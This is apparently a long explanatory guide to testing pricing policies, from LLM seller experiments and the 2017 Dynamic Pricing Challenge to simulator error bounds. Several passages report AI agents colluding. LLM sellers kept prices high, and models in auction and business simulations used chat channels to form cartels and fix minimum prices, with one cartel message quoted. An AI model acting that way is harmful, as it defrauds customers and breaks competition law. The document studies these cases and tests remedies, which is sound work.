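| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 2% | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had the highest prices and the lowest profits. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, and in 14 of 20 sessions their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Either measure alone would be misleading here, because the low profits suggest fierce competition while the high price index suggests a very successful cartel. In four of the all-Gemini sessions, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the Nash profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

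Opening prices explain much of the rest. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then both models mostly stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

This tendency not to respond lowered Gemini's profit. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but Gemini's profit measure was 59% and DeepSeek's was 87%. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude and then Gemini, which had held prices up. GPT, the only model that did not settle, earned the least.

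The evidence that mixing models raises or lowers prices is less firm than the ranking of profits. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differed clearly from its single-model counterparts after he corrected for testing seven at once. The market with one of each model did differ clearly in a secondary test. Lee also had no markets with three copies of one model and one of another, so a shop can't learn from the experiment whether it would gain by switching models while its competitors kept theirs.

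The ranking will also soon be out of date, as Lee acknowledges. His models are small and do little or no reasoning. The newest flagship that Fish and colleagues tested in the full pricing experiment is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and they ran it only with the profit prompt. Their follow-up work found that several Claude and Gemini models set high prices to varying degrees, but these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would price.

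### What the model sees

The same model can compete hard or keep prices high depending on how a shop connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tests two ways of connecting it in a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one wins every customer. In the first, the model receives both sellers' full price history and chooses one price per period. In the second, it receives a summary of its own results every 25 periods and returns a probability for each price on a list. The software then draws prices using those probabilities until the next update. The second method needs far fewer calls to the model.

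Prices stayed well above cost when both sellers used the first method, but soon fell almost to the lowest on the list when both used the second. To find out why, the researchers went back to the logit market and changed one feature of the first method at a time, with five runs for each change. Prices stayed high when the model returned probabilities instead of a price. They fell a lot when the researchers hid the rival's prices, and also when they replaced the full record with a summary, though individual runs varied widely.

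Against standard learning programs such as Exp3 and PPO, the summary-based seller took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. When two such programs faced each other, prices took a median of 600,000 periods to settle near cost, so 2,000 periods covers only the very beginning of their training. Programs that use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned learn much faster. One of these took 71% of the profit against a language model that used the full price record, by staying one or two price steps below it. The language model's advantage therefore depends on facing a slow learner, and a shop that tests only against slow learners will overestimate it.

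A short formula reproduces much of the summary-based seller's behaviour. It gives the price at position k on the list a score of

S_k = v_k − β_fail × φ_k − β_loc × max(k − m, 0).

Here v_k is the recent profit from that price, φ_k measures its recent failures, and m is the position of the price the seller has used most often lately. The last term makes the seller less likely to raise its price. The estimated weight on failures, β_fail, was close to zero. A seller that mixes these scores with its own recent prices came closer to the language model's final price level than any alternative rule in the comparison. A builder could use the formula to simulate a rival with little compute, as long as the real rival works from summaries, because the formula doesn't reproduce the high prices set by models given the full record.

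### When the sellers can talk

In the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, sellers could affect one another only through prices. A model that runs a whole shop may also have email or chat. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models in its business simulation, Vending-Bench, had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer, told only to maximise profit, repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels and agree on minimum prices. One model told another that "No undercutting ensures clearing at bidmax=63".

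A simulator that passes only prices between sellers can't reveal this behaviour. If the live agent will be able to send messages, the simulated agent needs the same tools, and somebody has to read the messages it sends.

### Attempts to bring prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The first added a warning to the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted a penalty from the profit shown to each seller. The penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharge above the Nash price, multiplied by a probability of detection that rose with the average market price. The sellers saw only the profit that remained and knew nothing about the formula. The third remedy was another seller that chose random prices around 1.47. Each remedy had seven sessions with each prompt:

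| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Price, sales prompt | Profit-prompt sessions above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The Nash price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.38 in the last, because the third seller takes some of the customers. The penalty worked even though the sellers didn't know about it, probably because it made high prices less profitable. By the end, it took only about 5% of the profit-prompt sellers' gross profit. A real regulator would find the penalty much harder to apply, since the formula uses the Nash price, which depends on costs and demand that outsiders rarely know. With the penalty, the two prompts no longer gave significantly different prices, but seven sessions are too few to show that the difference had disappeared.

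Written instructions against collusion have had mixed results. Most profit-prompt sessions stayed above the Nash price despite the warning. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. In that study, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the average price of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That is barely above cost, and each seller would earn about a tenth of the Nash profit. A shop that adds such an instruction should test whether its prices are now too low or still too high.

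## Scoring a policy against other adaptive sellers

A policy's profit depends on which rivals it faces, so a single score reflects the tester's choice of rivals as well as the policy's quality.

In a cross-play table, each row is a policy under test and each column is a rival. In this invented example, each cell gives the policy's weekly profit, followed by its share of the two sellers' combined revenue.

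| Policy (invented) | Against a price matcher | Against an undercutter | Against a learner | Average profit | Worst profit | Average revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 90 (48%) | 80 (42%) | 10 (15%) | 60 | 10 | 35% |
| Steady | 50 (50%) | 50 (48%) | 50 (52%) | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Volume | 40 (66%) | 45 (70%) | 35 (62%) | 40 | 35 | 66% |

Premium has the highest average profit, Steady has the best worst case, and Volume has the largest share of revenue despite the lowest average profit. The averages also depend on how often the shop meets each rival. If it expects to meet the learner half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, Premium's average falls to 47.5 and Steady's becomes the highest.

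Most shops should start with this weighted profit and then check the worst case. Revenue share is a poor substitute because it ignores costs and the size of the market. Two sellers each get half the revenue whether they both charge the Nash price or both charge the monopoly price, but they make more profit at the monopoly price. Regret is also a poor substitute when rivals react to the policy's prices.

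### Training an opponent to exploit the policy

A table can only reveal weaknesses that one of its rivals happens to exploit. To look for others, the builder can freeze the policy and train a new learner against it. Exploitability is the profit a policy loses when it meets an opponent trained specifically to beat it. For three simple policies in the two-seller market, the demand formula gives the results of a well-trained opponent:

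| Frozen policy | What the new opponent learns | Opponent's profit | Policy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 1.925 | Charge 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| Always charges 1.473 | Charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Copies the opponent's last price | Stay close to 1.925 | about 0.337 | about 0.337 |

The policy that always charges 1.925 earns 0.337 against its own copy, so it loses 0.137 when it faces the trained opponent instead. The policy that always charges the Nash price loses nothing, but it earns little against its own copy. The copying policy does best of the three, even though its opponent earns much more than it would against the Nash-price policy. Unlike chess players, both sellers in a market can gain at the customers' expense. The builder should therefore judge a policy by what it earns once the opponent has adapted, not by the opponent's profit.

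A trained opponent may also miss a weakness in the policy, as Tran and Yu's language models missed the price war. Testing against several opponents trained with different methods is more reliable. If the policy is a small table, the builder can calculate the best reply to it exactly, as Calvano and colleagues did for their Q-learners.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the measure before seeing any results, and decide whether it includes profit during learning. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, point out that most studies of Q-learning score only the settled policies, which makes exploration free, as it would not be in a live shop.
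2. Keep some rivals out of training, ideally including rules written by other people. In the experiment described in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants built pricing rules from simple parts, tried them out on prices they entered themselves, and then submitted them to compete against another participant's rule. Rules collected this way would make good test rivals because the builder's assumptions didn't shape them.
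3. Play every pairing, with each seller in both positions if the sellers take turns. Include each policy against its own copy, and add markets with more than two sellers.
4. Vary the number of customers, their price sensitivity and the random seeds. Give every policy the same random draws, so that a lucky week helps all of them equally.
5. Train new opponents against the best few policies, and run the deviation test on them.
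6. Report the whole table, with the number of runs and the spread of results in each cell.

### The Dynamic Pricing Challenge

The 2017 contest in which a price follower proved hard to beat used much of this procedure. It was held for a conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, and *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* is the organisers' report of the results. Eight teams each submitted a program, and the organisers ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation contained 28 duopolies, one for every pair of programs, and one oligopoly with all eight. Every market lasted 1,000 periods.

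The sellers offered the same product with unlimited stock. They could see all past prices but only their own sales, and the organisers told them only that prices above 100 were unlikely to be worthwhile. An average of 50 to 150 customers arrived per period, depending on the simulation. There were three types of customer. "Shoppers" bought from the cheapest seller if the price was low enough. Loyal customers, a third of the total on average, considered only one seller and would typically pay 1.5 to 2 times as much as shoppers. "Scientists" chose between the sellers according to two logit formulas. The mix of customers changed only between simulations.

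A program's score in one simulation was

score = ½ × (its revenue in the oligopoly / all revenue in the oligopoly + its revenue in its seven duopolies / all revenue in the 28 duopolies),

and its final score was the average over all 5,000 simulations. The programs ranked as follows:

| Program | How it set prices | Lines of code | Oligopoly rank | Duopoly rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
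| Logit | Fitted logit formulas to its sales and predicted rivals' prices | 226 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Greedy | Matched the lowest price from the previous period | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| B-Model | Switched between three demand models and plain trial and error | 1,010 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| WLS | Fitted a linear demand model and tried to out-earn its best rival | 387 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| OLS | Fitted linear models to its own prices and ignored rivals | 114 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
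| B-Bucket | Tried ten price ranges and took account of rivals' likely prices | 160 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B-Grid | Tried ten fixed prices and ignored rivals | 81 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| ML | Picked the best of six machine-learning models of demand | 325 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The organisers published the revenue shares only as a chart, but the duopoly half of the score can be estimated closely from their table of average duopoly revenues. Across all the duopolies, the shares range from 11.7% for ML to 13.2% for OLS and WLS, where an equal split would be 12.5%. The gaps were much wider with eight sellers. In one oligopoly the organisers describe in detail, where 72% of customers were loyal, B-Model took about 16% of the revenue and OLS took 5%. OLS was also erratic, taking almost 60% in one simulation.

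The same table gives each program's worst case and its share of the revenue in its own duopolies:

| Program | Average revenue per period | Lowest revenue, and against whom | Share of revenue in its duopolies | Duopolies won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 240 | 172, B-Bucket | 49% | 2 of 7 |
| WLS | 240 | 140, Greedy | 58% | 7 of 7 |
| Logit | 234 | 96, WLS | 52% | 3 of 7 |
| B-Grid | 230 | 169, B-Bucket | 45% | 2 of 7 |
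| B-Model | 224 | 176, Greedy | 51% | 4 of 7 |
| Greedy | 219 | 123, WLS | 50% | 4 of 7 |
| B-Bucket | 219 | 175, Logit and WLS | 53% | 4 of 7 |
| ML | 213 | 177, B-Bucket | 44% | 2 of 7 |

Logit won the contest despite having the lowest worst-case result of the eight programs, and ML came last despite having the highest. WLS out-earned every opponent, but OLS matched its average revenue while losing five of its seven duopolies. WLS's average price ranged from 3.50 to 13.10, depending on the opponent, and it kept opponents' revenue down to 175 per period. OLS charged 16 to 30 on average, which let both sellers earn more. The scoring formula favours OLS's approach because winning a market with little revenue adds little to the score. WLS and Logit had a combined revenue of only 249 when they met, compared with 542 for WLS and B-Grid.

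### Why the linear models did well with only one rival

In the duopoly, one customer in six was loyal to a given seller, compared with one in 24 in the eight-seller oligopoly. Loyal customers drop out gradually as a seller raises its price, so a straight line describes demand fairly well over a small range of prices. With eight sellers, most sales depend on being close to the cheapest, and a small price change can win or lose all the shoppers at once.

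OLS used only its own prices, so it could not account for the effect of rivals' prices on its sales. At a price of 10, it might sell to every shopper in one period and to none in the next, when a rival charged 9. In the oligopoly, it was the most expensive seller in 60% of periods, and its prices were commonly between 20 and 80. It also set its price to zero in 1% of periods, a tactic intended to confuse its rivals.

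WLS took account of rivals' prices, but only of their sum. It therefore treated two rivals charging 5 and 35 the same as two charging 20 each, although a shopper could pay 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. It also tried to maximise its own revenue minus that of its highest-earning rival. That goal makes sense against one rival but was a handicap against seven, because money spent on holding back one of them probably helped the other six as well. WLS dropped from first place in the duopolies to fourth in the oligopoly, while OLS fell much further, from second place to last.

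### Why 11 lines of code were hard to beat

In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition*, Greedy charges the lowest price of the previous period, unless that price is below the 10th percentile of prices from the last 30 periods. In that case it charges the 10th-percentile price, or 5 if that percentile is below 5. For example, if a rival drops to 6 when the 10th percentile is 8, Greedy charges 8.

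In the oligopoly, Greedy had the lowest price, alone or tied, in 46% of periods, second only to Logit with 55%. It had no demand model and reached these prices mostly by following Logit and B-Model, so it benefited from what they had learned. When a rival undercut it, Greedy usually matched the cut after one period, and the cut-off kept it out of the worst price wars. In the duopolies, Greedy had only one rival to copy. Its revenue was always within 20 of its opponent's, and it could not exploit a weak one, so it finished seventh.

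The market also suited the two leading programs. Demand never changed during a simulation, so experimenting after the opening periods was wasted, and only Logit and Greedy stopped doing it. B-Grid and B-Bucket chose at random in a fifth of all periods, and ML repeatedly discarded its data and started again in case the market had shifted. In a real market where demand shifts, ML's restarts might have helped. Logit also benefited because the scientists chose by logit formulas, and it did worse relative to WLS as the share of loyal customers rose. A shop should therefore rerun the contest with its own customers and costs instead of relying on the published ranking.

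The contest continued in later years with separate categories. EPFL's *Boris Kuznetsov wins first place in the Dynamic Pricing Competition* describes a 2020 edition with duopoly, oligopoly and e-commerce scenarios. According to Haensel AMS's *Dynamic Pricing Competition 2021 edition winners*, a team from the Technical University of Munich won the oligopoly category and shared first place in a "dynamic" category, while Matt Dickenson, a software engineer, won the duopoly. Haensel AMS's *Dynamic Pricing Competition 2022 edition winners* reports that Dickenson won the duopoly again. The different winners for duopoly and oligopoly fit the 2017 pattern, but the announcements add little evidence because they give no scores or program descriptions.

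### Simple rules against learning rivals

Greedy did well against programs that were trying to learn demand. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked whether a simple rule can also outperform reinforcement learning against a rival that is itself a reinforcement learner. They used the two-seller market with ten prices from the Nash price to the monopoly price. One seller was always a Q-learner, and the other was either a second Q-learner or a rule that charged one step (about 0.05) less than the rival's last price.

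Over 100 runs, the second seller made 0.320 per period as a Q-learner, at an average price of 1.79. It made 0.361 with the undercutting rule, at a price of 1.87. Rules that matched the rival's last price instead of undercutting it made 0.337, also more than the Q-learner made.

An undercutting rule follows its rival's price up as well as down, so it need not cause a price war. Suppose the Q-learner charges 1.92 and the rule charges 1.87. If the Q-learner drops to 1.62, it gains about 0.08 in that period. In the next period, the rule charges 1.57, and the Q-learner loses about 0.15 when it goes back to 1.92. The Q-learner eventually learns to stay at the top price whatever happens. Two Q-learners have more trouble finding such an arrangement because neither faces a fixed rule.

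Wang and colleagues also report that learning took about 40,000 periods against the rule and 350,000 against another Q-learner. Much of this difference may arise because they made random exploration fade almost seven times as fast against the rule. Even 40,000 periods would keep the rule's owner waiting about 110 years at one price a day. Software that changes prices every two minutes would cut that to eight weeks, but few products sell fast enough for two minutes of sales to be informative.

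The result also covers only part of the cross-play table. The demand formula supplies the two missing cells, if we assume that two undercutting rules stop at the lowest available price, which is the Nash price:

| Seller's profit | Rival is a Q-learner | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is a Q-learner | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| Seller undercuts | 0.361 | 0.223 |

The undercutting rule earns more than a Q-learner when the rival is a Q-learner, but much less when the rival also undercuts. If both sellers choose their software with this table in mind, one will use the rule and the other a Q-learner. A December 2025 revision of the paper works out when this happens in general. Part of the rule's gain against a Q-learner comes from the rival, which earns slightly less than it would against another Q-learner. If the seller uses a matching rule instead, both sellers gain.

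Wang and colleagues then built a more realistic market from the clicks and purchases of over 2.5 million consumers on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. With five sellers in the market, one could raise its profit by about 9% by switching from a learning algorithm to a simple rule. In the 2023 version, the rule came out ahead at every level of product similarity tested, but Wang and colleagues now say that the two programs fall into cycles of undercutting when products are close substitutes. Many marketplace sellers offer identical products, so they should test for such cycles before relying on the rule.

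### Choosing a learner's settings by cross-play

A builder who chooses a learner still has to set its learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and the best values depend on the rival's settings. To test this, Carissimo and colleagues gave each of two Q-learners ten possible values for each setting, or 1,000 combinations, and played all one million pairings 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. The products were identical, the cheaper seller won every customer, and the score was the average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning.

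A designer finds the best reply to a rival's settings by comparing the profits of all 1,000 of its own combinations against that rival and picking the most profitable. Only one pair of combinations in the table were best replies to each other. Both sellers in that pair used the same settings, and their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In every pairing with very high prices, the two sellers used different settings, and at least one designer could have earned more by changing its own. High profits in a published experiment are therefore a poor reason to copy its settings, since a competitor is free to choose different ones.

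### Three sellers who only met each other

Comparisons of newer learning methods often leave out cross-play. Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, compared four methods in a three-seller market built from a British online retailer's sales records. Each method trained for 400 sessions of 24 monthly prices with each of ten random seeds. Three of the methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC, train with information about the whole market, but each seller then sets prices using only its own information. MAPPO and MASAC are multi-seller versions of PPO and soft actor-critic. With the fourth method, IDDPG, each seller learns independently.

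| Method | Average profit | Spread across seeds (standard deviation) | Evenness of profits (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MADDPG | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| IDDPG | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| MASAC | −0.007 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Amma concludes that MAPPO "consistently achieves the highest average returns", but the study scored each policy only against sellers that used the same method and had trained alongside it. The 0.91 is therefore what MAPPO sellers earn when all three sellers use MAPPO. It may even reflect softer competition, because one of the paper's formulas defines the training goal as the average profit of all three sellers, which is what a single owner of the three shops would maximise. Another formula, however, gives each seller its own profit as the goal. The evenness score doesn't help a shop choose a policy either, because a shop has no reason to want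 its competitors to earn as much as it does.

The ranking is also statistically uncertain, because MAPPO's gaps with MADDPG and IDDPG are both smaller than their standard errors. With ten seeds, the gap with MADDPG is 0.12 (standard error about 0.31) and the gap with IDDPG is 0.29 (standard error 0.42). If the true gap between the top two, MAPPO and MADDPG, were 0.12, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 540 seeds per method, or fewer if both methods faced the same random demand. Another problem is that Amma sets each unit's cost at 70% of its selling price. If the software follows this literally, a discount also cuts the seller's costs and no sale can lose money, which makes MASAC's negative profit hard to explain.

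The missing test would take little computing power, since the original experiments ran on a home computer. Amma could put one trained MAPPO seller in a market with two MADDPG sellers, then two price matchers, then two MAPPO sellers from a different seed. If its profit held up in all three, the case for using it in a shop would be much stronger.

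## How simulated rewards mislead over time

A policy can do well against every opponent in a cross-play table and still lose money in a live shop, because all the matches took place in the same simulator. An error in the simulator affects every policy in the table, so comparing policies won't expose it. Many such errors barely change a single week's profit but matter in the long-run total, which the policy learned to increase.

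### A rival that never reacts

The easiest rival to simulate is a recording. The builder replays a competitor's prices from last year, and nothing the policy does can change them. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 2.00 and one moves to 1.80 for good. With a discount factor of 0.95, its long-run profit depends on what the other seller does next:

| Case | First-period profit | Long-run profit | Change |
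|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 2.00 | 0.333 | 6.67 | |
| One cuts, the rival never reacts | 0.421 | 8.43 | +26% |
| One cuts, the rival matches two periods later | 0.421 | 6.72 | +0.8% |
| One cuts, the rival matches in the next period | 0.421 | 6.63 | −0.6% |

A simulator in which the rival never reacts shows the 26% gain. First-period profit is the same whether or not the rival reacts, so a one-period test can't reveal the mistake.

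Training makes the problem worse because the learner looks for the most profitable price in the simulator. If the simulated rival's price stays at 2.00, the most profitable price is 1.69, with a reported gain of 31%. If the real rival matches 1.69 in the next period, the seller loses 7.5%.

*Dealing with the Dimensionality Curse in Dynamic Pricing Competition* (2018) measures how much this assumption reduces earnings in a different market. Its pricing program assumes that competitors' prices will not change, picks the best price on that basis, and recalculates at every update. Against a rival that always undercut it by a fixed amount, the program earned 94% to 98% of what a seller that knew the rival's rule and reaction time could have earned. The loss was probably small because this rival undercut at almost any price, so there was no shared high price to lose. The table above is a better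 guide to markets where rivals hold a high price until somebody cuts.

The study fixes this by estimating sales at each price between updates from records in which rivals reacted, instead of assuming that rivals keep their prices fixed. The program then earned 98% to 99% of the optimum without identifying the rival's pricing rule. These estimates cover only reactions that occur before the next update, so the simulator still needs a rival that responds in order to account for slower ones.

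In a live shop, the warning sign is that sales match the forecast just after a price cut and then fall below it. Before launch, the builder can rerun the policy against simulated rivals that match its price cuts after one, two and five periods, and see when the gain disappears.

### Small errors that add up

A simulated rival that does react may still react slightly too often or too rarely. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on how much such errors can distort a policy's long-run value. It measures the errors by L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next situation. If the real rival matches a price cut 30% of the time and the simulated rival does so 29% of the time, the probabilities of matching and not matching are each off by 0.01, so the L1 distance is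 0.02.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ × ε_T/[2(1 − γ)²].

Here V is the policy's real long-run value, V̂ is its simulated value, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in any period's reward, and ε_T is the largest L1 distance in any situation. The last term contains a square because a wrong transition affects every later period, and more wrong transitions can occur in each of those periods.

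Lobel and Parr replace this with a lower limit, which they prove is the lowest possible:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/[1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)].

If the simulated rewards are exact and the L1 distance is 0.02, the two formulas give these limits:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.19 |
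| 0.99 | 100 | 99.0 | 49.7 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the highest possible value by 10 and the possible error by 60. A simulator that leaves out rare price wars could produce an error this large. Suppose a seller earns 1 per period, but each period carries a 1% chance of a permanent price war that wipes out its profit. At a discount factor of 0.99, a simulator without price wars gives a value of 100, when the true value is about 50. At 0.90, it gives 10 instead of 9.2.

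When the simulator is also used to choose the policy, the loss can be up to twice the limit, because the simulator may overstate the chosen policy's reward and understate the best policy's reward. For a selling season with a fixed end, *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) derives a limit with a term that grows with n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of periods left. Going from 10 periods to 20 raises that factor from 45 to 190.

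These are worst cases. If a simulated rival wrongly matches a price cut but returns to its normal price two days later, the error soon stops mattering. The builder can check whether errors fade by starting the simulator from a recorded week, running it for 1, 4 and 26 weeks, and comparing each result with the records. If the gap keeps widening, the long-run values are unreliable.

One remedy is to use short rollouts, in which the simulator starts from a recorded situation, runs for a few periods, then restarts from another. With an L1 distance of 0.02, the simulated and real probabilities are guaranteed to overlap by at least 95% after 5 periods, but by only 37% after 100. The learner still needs an estimate of profit after the rollout ends. If that estimate leaves out competitors' retaliation, the policy will not account for it either. The case for short rollouts in pricing is based on this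 arithmetic, not on market trials.

### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

A learner tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated reward, which favours policies whose rewards the simulator overestimates. Suppose a shop compares 15 policies that each earn 0.300 per period, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.020. The highest of the 15 estimates will average about 0.335. With 1,000 such policies, the highest estimate will average about 0.365, even though every policy still earns 0.300.

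Learners exploit systematic errors even more easily. Those in Hazenberg and colleagues' study raised their prices because the customers in their demand model hardly reacted to price.

A reward that leaves something out can mislead in the same way. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates two 100-room hotels selling the same night over 30 days, at prices from 100 to 220. Hotel B follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms fill, the date approaches or demand strengthens. Hotel A learns with revenue as its only reward and can't see how many rooms Hotel B has left. In one version, Hotel A earned about 104 per available room, close to the 108 that Hotel B earned in the final experiment. But Hotel A filled 95% of its rooms at an average rate of 109, while Hotel B filled 77% at 141. If each occupied room cost 20 to service, Hotel A's 4% shortfall in revenue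 would become an 8% shortfall in profit.

Zhu and Chang recommend checking occupancy, the average rate and how often the policy charges each price, as well as revenue. Their remedy uses a model that predicts the probability of each price Hotel B might charge, and penalizes Hotel A's policy when its own price probabilities move away from that prediction. Without the penalty, Hotel A earned 3.7 less per room than Hotel B, and the L1 distance between their price distributions was 0.116. With a strong penalty, the revenue gap almost vanished and the distance fell to 0.021. The penalty keeps the policy close to prices seen in the market, but if Hotel B prices badly, Hotel A will learn to do the same.

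Experiments outside pricing show that a policy trained entirely in a learned simulator can fail badly at the real task. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) used four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. For each task, a program learned a simulator from a million steps of experience, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. When the program learned the simulator the usual way, by maximising the accuracy of its predictions, the policy failed at three of the four tasks. Dann and colleagues' alternative adds an opponent that searches for behaviour on which the simulator and the real task differ, then collects more data on that behaviour. Policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks.

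In a separate test on a pendulum, the method raised the simulator's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a simulator for training. A shop that used the method would have to charge real customers unusual prices to collect the extra data, so it would need strict limits on those prices.

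Building several simulators is a cheaper precaution. Alice's and Bob's models of the campus shop are an example, since both fit the sales records exactly:

| Hoodie price | Daily profit, Alice's model | Daily profit, Bob's model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.11 | $1.07 | $1.09 | $1.07 |
| $28 | $1.00 | $1.36 | $1.18 | $1.00 |

A shop that uses the average charges $28, while a cautious one charges $20 and gives up $0.29 a day if Bob is right. The simulators need to differ in their assumptions, such as how fast rivals react or whether customers remember discounts, because ten simulators with the same frozen rival would all lead to the same bad price cut.

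Pessimistic estimates apply similar caution to individual prices. In the version that Rawat describes, the learner subtracts a penalty from each price's estimated value, and the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records for that price. A price with 4 records gets five times the penalty of a price with 100, so the learner chooses a rarely tried price only if it looks much better. This helps keep the shop from overestimating untested prices, but the method can't find the best policy if the records never cover it.

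### Customers who remember and customers who wait

Many simulators draw new customers every period, so a discount today can't affect sales next week. Real customers may come to expect the discount. Rawat simulates a firm that offers each arriving customer a discount of up to 25%. Customers compare the offer with the average discount so far, and an offer below that average puts them off more than an offer the same amount above it attracts them.

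For a customer of typical price sensitivity, Rawat's formula gives these expected profits:

| Average discount so far | Profit at full price | Profit with 25% off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.264 | 0.280 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.211 |

The first discount raises profit by 6%. Once customers expect 25% off, the same discount earns 20% less than full price did at the start. Going back to full price would immediately cut profit to half its original level, so a seller that considers only the next sale keeps discounting. Rawat's short-sighted policy was the worst of the six compared. Over 40 customers, it earned 3.61, while a policy that mostly charged full price earned 3.95.

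Records of random discounts did not reveal this. When Rawat used them to estimate the six policies' values, the estimated ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true one. Random discounts average out, so the records contained hardly any customers who were used to full price. With records from seven past policies, each of which had kept discounts near its own level, the correlation rose to 0.70 and the average loss from picking the wrong policy fell from 0.21 to 0.04.

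Short random price changes measure the immediate effect of a price well but don't reliably show how customers' memory of past discounts affects demand. A shop also needs longer tests that keep some products or regions at full price and others on discount for weeks. The simulator can then track the average recent discount and include its effect on demand.

Customers who wait for sales cause a related error. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week at a profit of 10 each. In a sale week, it sells 160 at a profit of 7, so weekly profit rises from 1,000 to 1,120. A simulator with new customers each week counts all 60 extra buyers as a gain. But if more than 12 of them would have bought at full price the week before, the sale loses money. Unusually low sales before a predictable promotion suggest that customers are waiting, and low sales afterwards suggest that they stocked up. The simulator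 should carry these customers over from week to week instead of replacing them with new ones.

### How far ahead to look

A low discount factor limits the damage from small errors, but it can also hide the losses from retaliation. In the example, if a rival matches the cut from 2.00 to 1.80 in the next period, the seller gains 0.088 once and then loses 0.0067 in every later period. The losses outweigh the gain only if the discount factor is above about 0.93. Ending a training session early can also hide these losses. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut appears profitable in any session shorter than 24 periods.

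Tit-for-tat stopped deterring Tran and Yu's language model once they set its discount factor to 0. *Dealing with the Dimensionality Curse in Dynamic Pricing Competition* also reports that lower discount factors lead to lower prices.

The length of a period matters as much as the discount factor. At 0.95 per day, tomorrow's profit counts almost as much as today's. If the shop switches to five-minute price changes and keeps 0.95 per period, profit an hour away has a weight of 0.54, and profit a day away less than one millionth. A rival's overnight reaction then has practically no effect on what the policy learns. To keep the daily weight at 0.95, the discount factor per five-minute period must be about 0.9998.

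Looking further ahead requires a more accurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, under broad conditions, an imperfect simulator will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round. It then calculates how far ahead a learner can look before such a mistake can become large. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 periods at a discount factor of 0.90 and 100 at 0.99. For rewards between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

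H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2,

where δ is half the largest L1 distance. Within this horizon, the simulator and the real market never disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions. If ε is 1, the highest reward possible in a single period, and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 periods. Raising it to 101 periods requires a δ of 0.0001. A learner that looks about ten times further ahead therefore needs a simulator a hundred times more accurate.

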